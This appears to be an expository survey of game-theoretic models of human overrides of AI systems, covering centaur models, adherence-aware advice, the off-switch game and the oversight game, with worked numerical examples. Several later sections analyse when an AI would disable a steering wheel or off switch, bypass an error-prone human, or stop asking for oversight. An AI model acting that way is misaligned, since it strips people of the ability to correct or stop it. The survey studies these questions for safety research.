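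The simulations are narrow. Each plot varies either the error or the cost, so the plots don't show how the two interact, such as how much higher the cost must be to deter a human whose error is twice as large. The human is also too cautious in both tasks. A driver who underestimates the danger would move the car into a faster lane than the AI would choose. The same rule would predict her overrides, but they would cause extra accidents instead of slow trips.

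A more serious limitation is that the AI is never wrong. In NAIVE, its policy is already the best possible, so any override can only make the true expected result worse, whatever the error or the cost. A designer therefore can't use these simulations to decide whether to make overriding easier or harder in a car whose software sometimes makes mistakes.

The large gains of PURE, MIXED and STAT also depend on the AI knowing the human's error and her override cost exactly. Since MIXED gained so little over PURE, a designer who doubted the estimates could use PURE instead and lose almost nothing. The earlier working paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues suggests that the AI would keep some of the remaining gain with a rough estimate, though how much would depend on the task and the kind of mistake.

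The simulated human is just as idealized. She knows the AI's policy, chooses the best response according to her own model and carries it out without error. If a real driver sometimes overrides for no good reason, an AI that plans for her beliefs will not prevent those overrides. The AI would also have to infer her beliefs from her actions, but a driver who doesn't take the wheel may approve of the car's driving or may find it too much trouble to take over.

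## When the AI must learn what the human believes

The informed AI in the 2017 game is given the human's transition model and her override cost before the trip begins. A car with a new driver has neither, so it must infer how dangerous she thinks the road is and how much she minds the effort of intervening, based only on when she takes the wheel. Çelikok and colleagues designed their centaur model for this situation.

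In this game, the human sees each proposal before she responds, and an override costs her $c$ and the AI a separate amount $c_{\text{AI}}$. The AI finds out about an override only afterwards, so it has to choose each proposal by predicting her response. The players can also differ in ways other than their transition models, such as how they discount the future.

### A human who expects agreement

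Her response depends on what she expects the AI to do later in the trip. But if the AI models her, and she models the AI, including its model of her, the reasoning never ends. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this regress by using the machine-optimistic human, who assumes that the AI will do what she would do from the next step on. They argue that people often use optimism as a shortcut when a full calculation is too hard, and they present this as one of many human models their framework could include.

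Her override rule follows in a few lines. Let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be the value, by her model, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following her own best policy, and let $\hat{V}(s)$ be the value of following that policy from the start. If she allows the AI's proposal $a$, she expects $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, because she thinks the AI will agree with her afterwards. If she overrides it, she will choose her favorite action, for $\hat{V}(s) - c$. She therefore overrides when

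$$\hat{V}(s) - \hat{Q}(s,a) > c$$

This rule divides the AI's actions in each state into those she accepts and those she does not. She always accepts her favorite action, since it makes the left-hand side zero. If the AI proposes an action she won't accept, she carries out her favorite one and the AI incurs $c_{\text{AI}}$, which it could have avoided by proposing her favorite action itself. So unless the designer rewards the AI for overrides, an AI that knows her never has a reason to provoke one. It faces an ordinary MDP without the actions she would override, and it can find the best policy by working backwards from the end.

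Planning was much harder in the 2017 game because the human responded to the AI's plans for later steps. The optimistic human ignores those plans. On the mountain road, she lets the car drive by the last exit because she expects it to take the pass, which she values at 4, whereas forcing the exit would leave her with 1. At the fork, the AI proposes the tunnel. She thinks the pass is better by 4, but overriding costs 10, so she accepts. The true result is 5, more than the AI could get from any commitment in the 2017 game. By her own estimate, however, she is left with 0 and should have forced the exit. A real driver would presumably be less optimistic on the next trip, but the human in this model stays just as optimistic.

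Small concessions can also add up. If overriding costs 0.05, then at each of 100 steps the AI can take an action that she considers up to 0.05 worse than her favorite. Without discounting, the trip could be worth 5 less to her than she expected at the start, though she never saw a reason to override. The rule still gives her some protection. Overriding at all 100 steps would also have cost her 5, so by her own model she never does worse than if she had taken over for the whole trip.

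### Learning from what she allows

An AI that doesn't know the human starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each kind of human it might be working with. Each kind has a model of the task and an override cost. There are infinitely many kinds, but if the task has finitely many states and actions, they produce only finitely many patterns of overrides. Çelikok and colleagues therefore draw a limited sample of kinds, called particles, and calculate in advance how each would respond to every proposal.

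After each response, the AI updates the candidates' weights with Bayes' rule:

$$w_{\text{new}}(h) \propto w(h)\, P(\text{response} \mid h, s, a)$$

Here $w(h)$ is the weight of candidate $h$. A machine-optimistic human applies her rule without error, so the probability on the right is always 0 or 1. Any candidate that would have responded differently gets weight 0, and the rest share its former weight.

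In the three-lane example, the human thinks the slow lane is better than the medium lane by 2.5 and better than the fast lane by 6. Suppose the AI knows this but thinks her override cost is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7. It proposes the medium lane and she accepts, which rules out a cost of 1. If it proposes the fast lane on the next trip and her cost is 7, she accepts and the result is 9.6. If her cost is 3 or 5, she moves to the slow lane, and the result after the shared override cost is 3 or 1, respectively. The average is about 4.53, compared with 7.82 for staying with the medium lane. But the AI has a one-in-three chance of learning that she accepts the fast lane, which would gain 1.78 on every later trip. Proposing the fast lane is therefore worthwhile if at least six more trips will follow.

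The AI in the centaur model makes such trade-offs by simulation. It draws a candidate according to the current weights and plays out a future in which that candidate responds to its proposals. It repeats this many times, drawing a new candidate each time, and then takes the action with the best average result. Its later moves in each simulated future can depend on the candidate's earlier responses, so the average includes the benefit of what the AI would learn.

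The human's responses may not be enough for the AI to work out both her beliefs and her cost of overriding. In the three-lane example, she multiplies every accident risk by 25, and at a cost of 7 she accepts any lane. A human who multiplies the risks by only 10 values the fast, medium and slow lanes at 6, 6.2 and 6, so at a cost of 3 she also accepts any lane. The AI couldn't tell these two humans apart with any sequence of proposals on this road, and it doesn't need to as long as nothing else changes. But if a designer made overriding easier and reduced each cost by 2, only the first human would start to override the fast lane.

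Ruling out candidates after a single response is also risky with real people. If a driver grabs the wheel by accident, the AI could eliminate the only candidate who resembles her. Çelikok and colleagues can replace lost candidates with slightly altered copies of the remaining ones. Another remedy is to assume a less predictable human, as Korkmaz and Bıyık's model does. In that model, a human who thinks the slow lane is better by 6 overrides the fast lane with probability 0.84 if the cost of overriding is 5, and 0.16 if it is 7. An override therefore multiplies the odds of the lower cost against the higher one by about five, but doesn't rule out either.

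The AI also needs to know how unpredictable the human is. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies an adviser with a similar problem. The agents it advises depart from a recommendation only for an action that is at least as good for them, and they favor larger gains, but the adviser does not know how strongly. It therefore learns only from which departures can occur, not from how often they do. An override by such an agent still shows that she expected no loss from it, but her acceptance shows much less because she may have passed up a gain.

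### Two experiments

Çelikok and colleagues tested the learning AI on two tasks, running each experiment with 19 random seeds. One was the drive to the vegan restaurant, where the passenger discounts a reward $t$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

instead of $\gamma^t$. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it can reverse a person's preferences as a reward gets closer. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 and a vegan meal two steps further on is worth 10. With $k = 7.5$, the value used in one of the experiments, the passenger prefers the meal from ten steps away, by 0.110 to 0.066. One step from the doughnut shop, she prefers the doughnut, by 0.59 to 0.43. With ordinary discounting at 0.95 per step, the meal is always worth about 1.8 times as much as the doughnut.

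The AI knew neither $k$ nor the override cost. At intermediate costs, where the passenger accepts only the detour, the AI tried the shortest route in the first episodes, and switched to the detour after she took the wheel near the doughnut shop. At lower costs it learned that it could only drive her to the doughnut shop, and at higher costs that it could take the shortest route. It could also take the shortest route when the passenger's $k$ was 0.5 or less, because her discounting was close enough to its own that they agreed on the route.

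The other task was the food and shelter grid from the 2017 simulations. The human's error was 0.45, so she expected straight moves to fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves to fail every time. Her override cost was 0.05 and the AI's was 0.2. The AI's prior was uniform over errors from 0 to 0.45 and override costs from 0 to 0.5.

The AI identified her model in about the first 10 of 100 steps. Over the run, it did consistently better than a naive AI and better than the human's own policy, because in some states she allowed it to move diagonally. But the test was favorable, since the simulated human followed exactly the kind of rule that the AI assumed and only two numbers about her were unknown. The result shows that a few responses are enough to choose among well-specified candidate models, but the test didn't include a person who fits none of them.

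### When the AI is the one in error

In a second version of the grid experiment, the human now had the correct model, and the AI believed that diagonal moves always fail. A naive AI did very badly because the human overrode it so often. If she had overridden it at every step, its penalties alone would have totaled 20. The learning AI soon did about as well as the human would have alone. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that her overrides effectively taught it a better policy.

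The AI improved without changing its beliefs about the grid. It learned which moves the human would accept and followed her to avoid the penalty of 0.2. This worked because overriding cost her 0.05, so she tolerated only small departures from her own policy. The AI would have learned less from a more tolerant human. For example, if the three-lane road is as dangerous as she believes and overriding costs 3, the AI will learn that she accepts the medium lane and keep using it, although the slow lane is better.

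The AI also uses the same method whether it or the human is mistaken. To learn about the road from an override, it would have to treat her action as evidence about the accident risk, which requires an estimate of how likely she is to be right. The centaur model has a prior over what she believes, but not over whether her beliefs are more accurate than the AI's.

### Disagreeing about a hidden state

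Çelikok and colleagues also consider tasks in which the players can't see all of the state, so they can disagree about the current state as well as what will happen next. In one example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. It knows where the rocks are but has to measure their quality with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. The AI correctly believes that the sensor works well from far away, while the human believes that it works very badly.

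The AI prefers to measure every rock from the starting corner and then collect the good ones. The human prefers to drive to each rock and measure it there, where both agree that the sensor makes no errors. They could compromise by measuring from partway, but she may trust that reading less than the AI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reading from this distance is right 90% of the time, that she thinks it is right 55% of the time, and that both start at even odds that the rock is good. After one "good" reading, the AI is 90% sure that the rock is good and she is 55% sure, so she may still refuse to let the rover pick it up.

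The AI could repeat the measurement until the human is convinced. For her to become 90% sure, the "good" readings have to outnumber the "bad" ones by 11, which takes about 14 readings on average for a good rock. If the rover can reach the rock in fewer than 14 steps, driving there is quicker than convincing her, so the AI can't save time even if it is right about the sensor.

Moving around doesn't bring the players' beliefs together either. In some tasks it would, because random changes make old information irrelevant. If a storm replaced all the rocks, the players' beliefs about the old ones would no longer matter. Çelikok and colleagues describe this effect with an earlier theorem by Boyen and Koller. The overlap between two starting states is the total probability that their next-state distributions share. If the smallest overlap between any two states is $\alpha$, then one step reduces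 the difference between two players' beliefs to at most $1 - \alpha$ times what it was. (The theorem measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions, and assumes that the players agree on the transition model.) With the rover, $\alpha$ is zero because its actions never change the rocks. Only measurements can reduce the disagreement, and each one takes time.

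An AI that could explain itself might avoid some of this. The authors suggest letting it show the human its predictions, and they note that a human who can learn might correct her view of the sensor. The machine-optimistic human in their model cannot correct her view, however often the distant readings prove right.

### A human who departs from advice at random

It is possible to plan for overrides without explaining them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that a person follows an algorithm's recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what she was doing before. If $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ her usual one, the policy that she actually carries out is

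$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Even this simple human can make good advice harmful. In one of their examples, a doctor's usual treatment leads to an outcome worth 1 in every later period. A new treatment adds 0.1 on the way and leads to the same outcome if she follows it up as recommended, but her usual follow-up leads to an outcome worth −1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.5, her current practice is worth 0.5 and the recommended policy is worth 0.55. If she follows each recommendation half the time, the value falls to 0.275, because she often starts the new treatment and then follows it up wrongly. The recommendation improves on her current practice only if $\theta$, the probability that she follows each recommendation, is above 0.95.

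Departing from advice can also help. In another version of the example, her usual follow-up is better than the recommended one, but she would never have tried the new treatment by herself. Following the advice half the time then yields 0.775. Departing from the advice can't help in this way when either the algorithm's policy or her own is already the best possible, as the AI's was in the 2017 simulations.

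Once we know $\theta$ and the usual policy, planning is easy. The person becomes part of the environment, with new transition probabilities for each recommendation:

$$\mu'(s' \mid s, a) = \theta\,\mu(s' \mid s, a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi_{\text{base}}(b \mid s)\,\mu(s' \mid s, b)$$

The rewards change in the same way, and the result is an ordinary MDP. Because $\theta$ is fixed, the human's behavior does not shift when the AI's policy does, so the earlier objection to treating her as part of the environment does not apply. If the algorithm knows only a range for $\theta$, planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best guaranteed result. The same recommendation is optimal against a person who times her departures from it to do the most damage, provided she gives it a weight of at least $\theta$ each time.

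How much an algorithm loses by ignoring $\theta$ depends on what the person does when she departs from its advice. In a simulated maintenance task, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that the largest loss was 13.34% if the operator's usual policy was never to repair the machine, and 4.01% if it was to repair the machine after it broke down. In a medical task, the largest loss was 6.52% if the usual policy was always to give a low dose of a drug, 0.97% if it was a medium dose, and almost nothing if it was a high dose.

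A fixed probability poorly describes a human who calculates whether to override. Suppose the AI has proposed the medium lane on ten trips and the fast lane on ten, at an override cost of 3. The human accepted the medium lane every time and overrode the fast lane every time. An AI that fits a single $\theta$ to these trips will estimate it at one-half. It will then propose the fast lane, expecting 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.3, but she will override it again and the result will be 3.

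Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also allow $\theta$ to depend on the state and the recommended action, which solves this problem. The machine-optimistic human becomes a special case, with $\theta = 1$ for the actions she accepts, $\theta = 0$ for the others, and her favorite policy as the usual one. But the AI then has far more to learn. On a grid of 25 squares with eight moves, it must learn 200 probabilities, and more if they also depend on where the food is and whether the shelter is broken. Çelikok and colleagues' AI had to learn only the human's error and her cost, so it could use an override in one corner of the grid to predict what she would do in the others. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses an even more general model, which allows any probability distribution over the person's actions, given the advice and the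 situation.

The case for such models is that people depart from advice for many reasons. They may know something the algorithm doesn't, have other goals, or distrust machines. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn that a method that assumes one of these reasons will err when the person has a different one. To the AI in the centaur model, a driver who avoids the fast lane because her exit is coming up looks like one who is afraid of accidents. If the AI concludes that she overestimates every risk, it will also misjudge what she will accept on other roads. An AI that had only counted her overrides in that lane would not make that mistake on other roads.

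With both approaches, the AI learns nothing when the human already agrees with it. If it recommends what she would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice. One response is to advise less often, as in *Learning to Make Adherence-aware Advice*, where the AI can stay silent and save its recommendations for the moments that matter most.

### When the human changes too

The humans considered so far respond the same way on the hundredth trip as on the first. Real drivers get tired of a car that keeps proposing things they dislike, or come to trust one that drives well. *When not to help* (2025) treats a person's engagement and her willingness to follow advice as hidden states. The AI sees the task and whether each of her decisions was correct, and must use this to estimate her state and plan when to offer help. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) studies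 how to learn when adherence depends on what the system does. It proves that, with high probability, the total loss from having to learn grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the total loss, so the average loss per step shrinks.

Forgetting can also change her beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who acts sensibly on what she remembers, but whose memories fade or become distorted. In the test, she has to look at an object in a maze and then go to the matching exit. The AI considers several possible memory capacities and, for each, simulates many versions of what she might now remember. It gives more weight to those that predict her actions. In simulations, it recovered her true memory capacity in fewer than 100 steps. The paper also describes an assistant that uses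 such estimates to decide whether the user needs direct advice or just a reminder. If a driver has forgotten that a road is closed, a reminder could prevent an override without she and the AI having to compromise on the route.

Real takeovers also last longer than one step. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, the chance that a supervisor hands back control can depend on how long she has held it. This makes her overrides harder to interpret. If a driver takes the wheel shortly before a junction and keeps it until she has turned, she may not have objected to the lane the car was in. An AI that applies the one-step rule would take the override as evidence that she objected to the lane.

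The human may also have to learn about the AI. In *"Trust me on this"* (2025), a person can take over from a software agent for a fixed number of steps, at a cost. She could calculate the best times to do so if she knew the agent's policy, but she usually does not. The paper therefore tries to improve her understanding of where the agent performs well or badly, instead of changing what the agent does. Her own experience may not teach her this. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a decision-maker who sees how a case turns out only if she acts, as when a doctor learns whether a patient was ill only by ordering a biopsy. Even if she reasons correctly about what she sees, she may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

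In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the human knows what she wants, but the AI knows more about what its proposal would do, as when a software agent has read a codebase that its supervisor has not. She may therefore override a proposal because it conflicts with her goals, or only because she lacks the AI's information.

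## Changing who may override whom

So far, the human could always override the AI if she was willing to bear the cost. In the three-lane example with an override cost of 3, an AI that disabled the steering wheel would take the fast lane every time and get 9.6, compared with about 8.07 from the best policy she accepts. But an AI that was wrong about the road would also disable the wheel, and the result would then be 0.

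### An AI that can disable its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI would choose to leave a human in control. A robot has one possible action, whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance picks $U$ at the start. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It moves first and can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

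| The robot | Human presses the off switch | Human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | $U$ |

If she always makes the better choice, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The game's central result is that the robot can't expect to do better by deciding for itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

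The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the larger of the values of acting at once and switching off. The inequality holds because a human who sees $U$ before choosing can do at least as well as a robot that must choose without seeing it. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth 10 and probability 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 6 because the human will stop the action exactly when it would do harm.

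The robot defers because it is uncertain. If it were sure the action was worth 10, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, and any chance of a human mistake would make it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

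If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth 6 − 10$e$ in the example above. Acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better if $e$ is below 40%, which is also the probability that the action is harmful. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that was 95% sure of its action would bypass a human who made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

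Real people probably make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the human allow the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting over its next-best option is

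$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done alone, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on $U$. The second is what it would lose on average if she reversed its decisions at random. If she decided whether to press the switch by tossing a coin, the first term would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

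In the paper's simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A designer who exaggerates that uncertainty so that the robot always defers makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game has no override cost. If pressing the switch costs both players $c$, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, -c)]$, which is at least as much as acting immediately but can be less than switching off. For example, a robot that is 95% sure its action would do harm should cancel the action itself and spare the human the effort.

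The result also depends on the human knowing $U$, which includes knowing what the action will lead to. In the 2017 intervention game she is wrong about that, so the AI has no reason to trust her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit, that the robot learns about $U$ only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself.

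### Overriding only when asked

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the robot's choice between acting and deferring to tasks with many steps. Like the intervention game, it starts from an MDP. A fixed, trained policy proposes an action in each state. The AI decides whether to carry it out ("play") or defer to the human ("ask"), and the human simultaneously decides whether to "trust" or "oversee".

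| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| **AI asks** | Proposed action | Human may replace the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human's choice is irrelevant if the AI decides to play, whereas in the intervention game an override makes the AI's choice irrelevant. Overman and Bayati leave out forced overrides, both to represent settings where they are too costly or impossible and to isolate the AI's reasons for deferring.

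The obvious worry is that the AI will ask too rarely. Their local alignment theorem gives two conditions under which an AI that benefits from asking less cannot harm the human by doing so. One is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function $\Phi$ tracks what each player gains by changing their own policy. If the AI changes its policy and the human doesn't, the AI's value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$, and the same holds for the human. Each player's value can then be written as

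$$V_{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D_{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}})$$

$$V_{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D_{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}})$$

where the extra term $D$ depends only on the other player's policy. The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in a single state:

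$$D_{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}^{\text{play}}) \ge D_{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}^{\text{ask}})$$

Suppose the AI gains 2 by making this switch. Its extra term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so the whole gain comes from $\Phi$. The human's value contains the same $\Phi$, and her extra term has not fallen, so she also gains at least 2. Overman and Bayati repeat this argument to show that if the AI stops asking in one state after another, and each switch benefits the AI, the human never loses.

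The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the change in $D_{\text{H}}$ is the human's gain minus the AI's gain. The ask-burden assumption therefore requires that she gain at least as much as the AI whenever it stops asking. An AI that gained from escaping supervision while leaving her worse off would violate this assumption, so the theorem would not cover it.

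Overman and Bayati treat the two conditions as a specification for designers to meet. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then it is trivial that what benefits one benefits the other. They also describe a version in which the human can only shut the system down and being asked takes effort on her part. This version requires that she value each proposal at least as highly as the AI does, which excludes an AI that overvalues its own proposals.

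They also prove a weaker result for rewards that are only approximately shared. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a $\kappa$ of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 40.

### The cheapest safe policy

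The other main theorem assumes a shared reward with three penalties:

$$R = -\lambda\, \mathbb{I}\{\text{unsafe action}\} - c_{\text{ask}}\, \mathbb{I}\{\text{ask}\} - c_{\text{over}}\, \mathbb{I}\{\text{oversee}\}$$

The designer lists the unsafe actions in each state. Overman and Bayati consider the case where at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. They prove that neither player alone can improve on the safe pair with the least asking and overseeing while keeping the system safe. The penalty $\lambda$ never applies to safe policies, so their reward consists only of deductions for asking and overseeing. The pair with the smallest deductions therefore already has the highest reward of any safe pair.

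This doesn't guarantee that the players will find the pair. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty is 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. With these values, the shared rewards in a state where the proposal is certain to be unsafe are as follows.

| | Trust | Oversee |
|---|---|---|
| **Play** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Ask** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is by far best for the AI to ask and the human to oversee. But if the human always trusts, the AI gains nothing by asking and loses 0.1. If the AI always plays, the human likewise gains nothing by overseeing and loses 0.1. Playing and trusting is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it always leads to the unsafe action. Standard learning methods for potential games approach an equilibrium, but it may not be the safe one.

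With these numbers the players would rarely get stuck, because asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than one time in 500. They are more likely to get stuck when accidents are rare. If the proposal has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, the expected penalty is 0.5, and asking is worthwhile only if she oversees more than one time in five. If she oversees less often than that, the AI has a reason to stop asking, which gives her a reason to stop overseeing, although they would lose less if the AI always asked and she always oversaw.

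Safety may also reduce performance on the original task, which the shared reward ignores. Overman and Bayati show that if each correction reduces expected performance on that task by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $100\varepsilon$. A shutdown usually violates the condition on each correction because it ends the task.

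### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati tested the game on a 10 × 12 grid, where a software agent had learned to follow dirt paths to a goal. They then put lava across the paths in three places, all on the agent's usual route. The simulated human could recognize danger but did not know the way to the goal. When she corrected the agent, she picked a random action that avoided the lava.

The AI and the human each learned from the shared reward when to ask and when to oversee. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached the goal. Both players started out intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%. That rate is still high, partly because random corrections don't always help. On the route shown in the paper, one correction moved the agent left, the trained policy moved it back right, and the AI had to ask again.

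The players learned to avoid the lava through penalties for entering it. With a batch size of 32, they may have needed as many as 80,000 runs before they stopped entering it. Such mistakes are harmless on a grid, but a real system would need to make them in a good simulator.

The larger experiment used two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the human. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated tools such as email and payment services. The user's instructions leave out something important. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. In another, the assistant has to give guests access to a smart lock and may pick the wrong guests or leave access open for too long.

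The researchers turned each scenario into a small MDP with seven to ten states, an average of two or three of which were risky decision points. They trained the models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4, and the models learned to distinguish risky decision points from other states.

| | Risky states | Safe states |
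|---|---|---|
| AI model asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" model oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The results varied more between runs than the averages suggest. In one run, the AI asked in 19.3% of safe states. Still, the models learned to coordinate without communicating, and did so in scenarios that were not used in training.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether oversight by people would help, because the MDP guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the "human" oversaw at a risky state. A real supervisor might approve the wrong guest list, or miss the problem because the assistant had already asked her about 50 harmless steps. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

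### An AI that sees no reason to ask

An AI can ask for help only with risks it recognizes. In both experiments, the AI had learned from penalties which states were dangerous. But suppose the three-lane road is as dangerous as the human believes, while the AI still thinks the fast lane is almost safe. In the intervention game at a cost of 3, she moves the car to the slow lane and the result is 3. If she can override only when asked, the AI expects 9.6 from playing and only 3 from letting her intervene, so it takes the fast lane without asking and the result is 0.

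When the AI is right, the same restriction prevents a harmful override and raises the result from 3 to 9.6. Removing the override therefore has the same effect here as raising its cost to 7. The average result exceeds the 6 she would get by driving alone only if she is right on fewer than 37.5% of trips.

The guarantees don't cover this disagreement, even if both players have the same reward. Playing instead of asking gains 6.6 by the AI's model but loses 3 by the human's, because she values the fast lane at 0 and the slow lane after an override at 3. The potential-game condition rules out such a conflict by requiring both players to use the same transition probabilities. The local alignment theorem also assumes that the AI actually benefits from playing, so it doesn't apply if the AI is wrong about that.

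Without overrides, the AI also loses a source of information. Çelikok and colleagues' AI learned which moves the human would accept because she could reject the others, whether or not it expected the rejections. An AI that never asks would get no such corrections, and could keep taking the fast lane until enough accidents changed its estimate of the risk.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

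In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the AI still chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, but only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows how likely its proposal is to lead to each one. To keep the analysis manageable, the game has separate rounds, and actions in one round do not affect the physical state of later rounds.

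The paper's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth 430 to her on average. If the bracket is failing, the stack topples 70% of the time and the robot drops the item 20% of the time, for an average value of −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects

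$$0.7 \times 430 + 0.3 \times (-840) = 49$$

from the grab and would let it go ahead. The robot doesn't know her priorities. It thinks she is equally likely to be an operator with these values or one who would accept the grab in any case. Asking costs 100 and stopping the robot is free.

What happens depends on how the operator interprets the robot's question. If she ignores the fact that it asked, she still expects 49 and lets it continue. The robot foresees this, doesn't waste 100 on asking, and pulls down the stack. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question itself tells her about the bracket, and she stops the grab. Averaged over sound and failing shelves and both kinds of operator, this protocol gains

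$$0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$$

compared with never asking.

An operator who ignores what the question reveals will stop the robot only if she already puts the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Below that level, she allows accidents that the robot could have helped to prevent. If she trusts the question as a sign of a hazard, her initial estimate no longer matters. She would stop the robot even if it also asked her about 80% of safe grabs, because a question would still raise her estimate from 30% to about 35%, just above the threshold. But she would then also stop many safe grabs, and the benefit of asking would disappear.

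In the off-switch game, deferring to a rational human could never do harm because she knew the action's value. Here, the operator reasons correctly from what she knows and still approves a harmful action, so letting her decide prevents such harm only if she also has the robot's information.

The failure also depends on the interface, which lets the robot ask or go ahead but not withdraw its proposal. The robot in the off-switch game could withdraw by switching itself off. If the two kinds of operator are equally likely, withdrawing the grab is better than carrying it out unless the more tolerant operator values it at over 840 despite the hazard. Letting the robot cancel would therefore prevent many of these accidents, even if nobody trusted its questions.

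In a repeated game, the operator can learn about the hazard from the accidents themselves. A failing bracket causes a dropped item or a toppled stack on 90% of attempts, and a sound one never does, so she usually needs only one accident to find out. The paper also considers a robot that asks even though she will ignore the question at first. If she takes it into account from the next round on, she can prevent all later accidents. Always asking about hazards is then better than never asking if the robot's probability that she cares about accidents exceeds

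$$\frac{100}{840\gamma}$$

which is about 12.5% at a discount factor of 0.95. The paper compares only these two policies and leaves the best long-run policy as an open problem.

### When the AI overrides the human

The AI can also be the one that overrides the human. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), a person plays chess and an AI may replace up to a set share of her moves. The AI is a far better player than she is, but the best replacement may not be the move a strong chess engine would play.

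The engine rates each move as if perfect play will follow, but the person has to continue the game herself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine's move leads to a certain win if she finds a difficult sequence of replies. She finds it 40% of the time and loses otherwise, so the move is worth 0.4 to her. A simpler move is worth 0.65 to her. If the AI doesn't intervene, she can expect 0.5. The engine's move would therefore lower her expected result from 0.5 to 0.4, even though it is objectively the best move.

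Narayanan and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of an override with values that assume she keeps playing as she normally does. If $\pi_H$ is her policy, replacing her move in position $s$ with move $a$ gains

$$\Delta(s, a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s, a) - V^{\pi_H}(s)$$

In the example, this is −0.1 for the engine's move and 0.15 for the simpler move. An AI that ignores the difference makes the same kind of mistake as the naive AI in the 2017 game.

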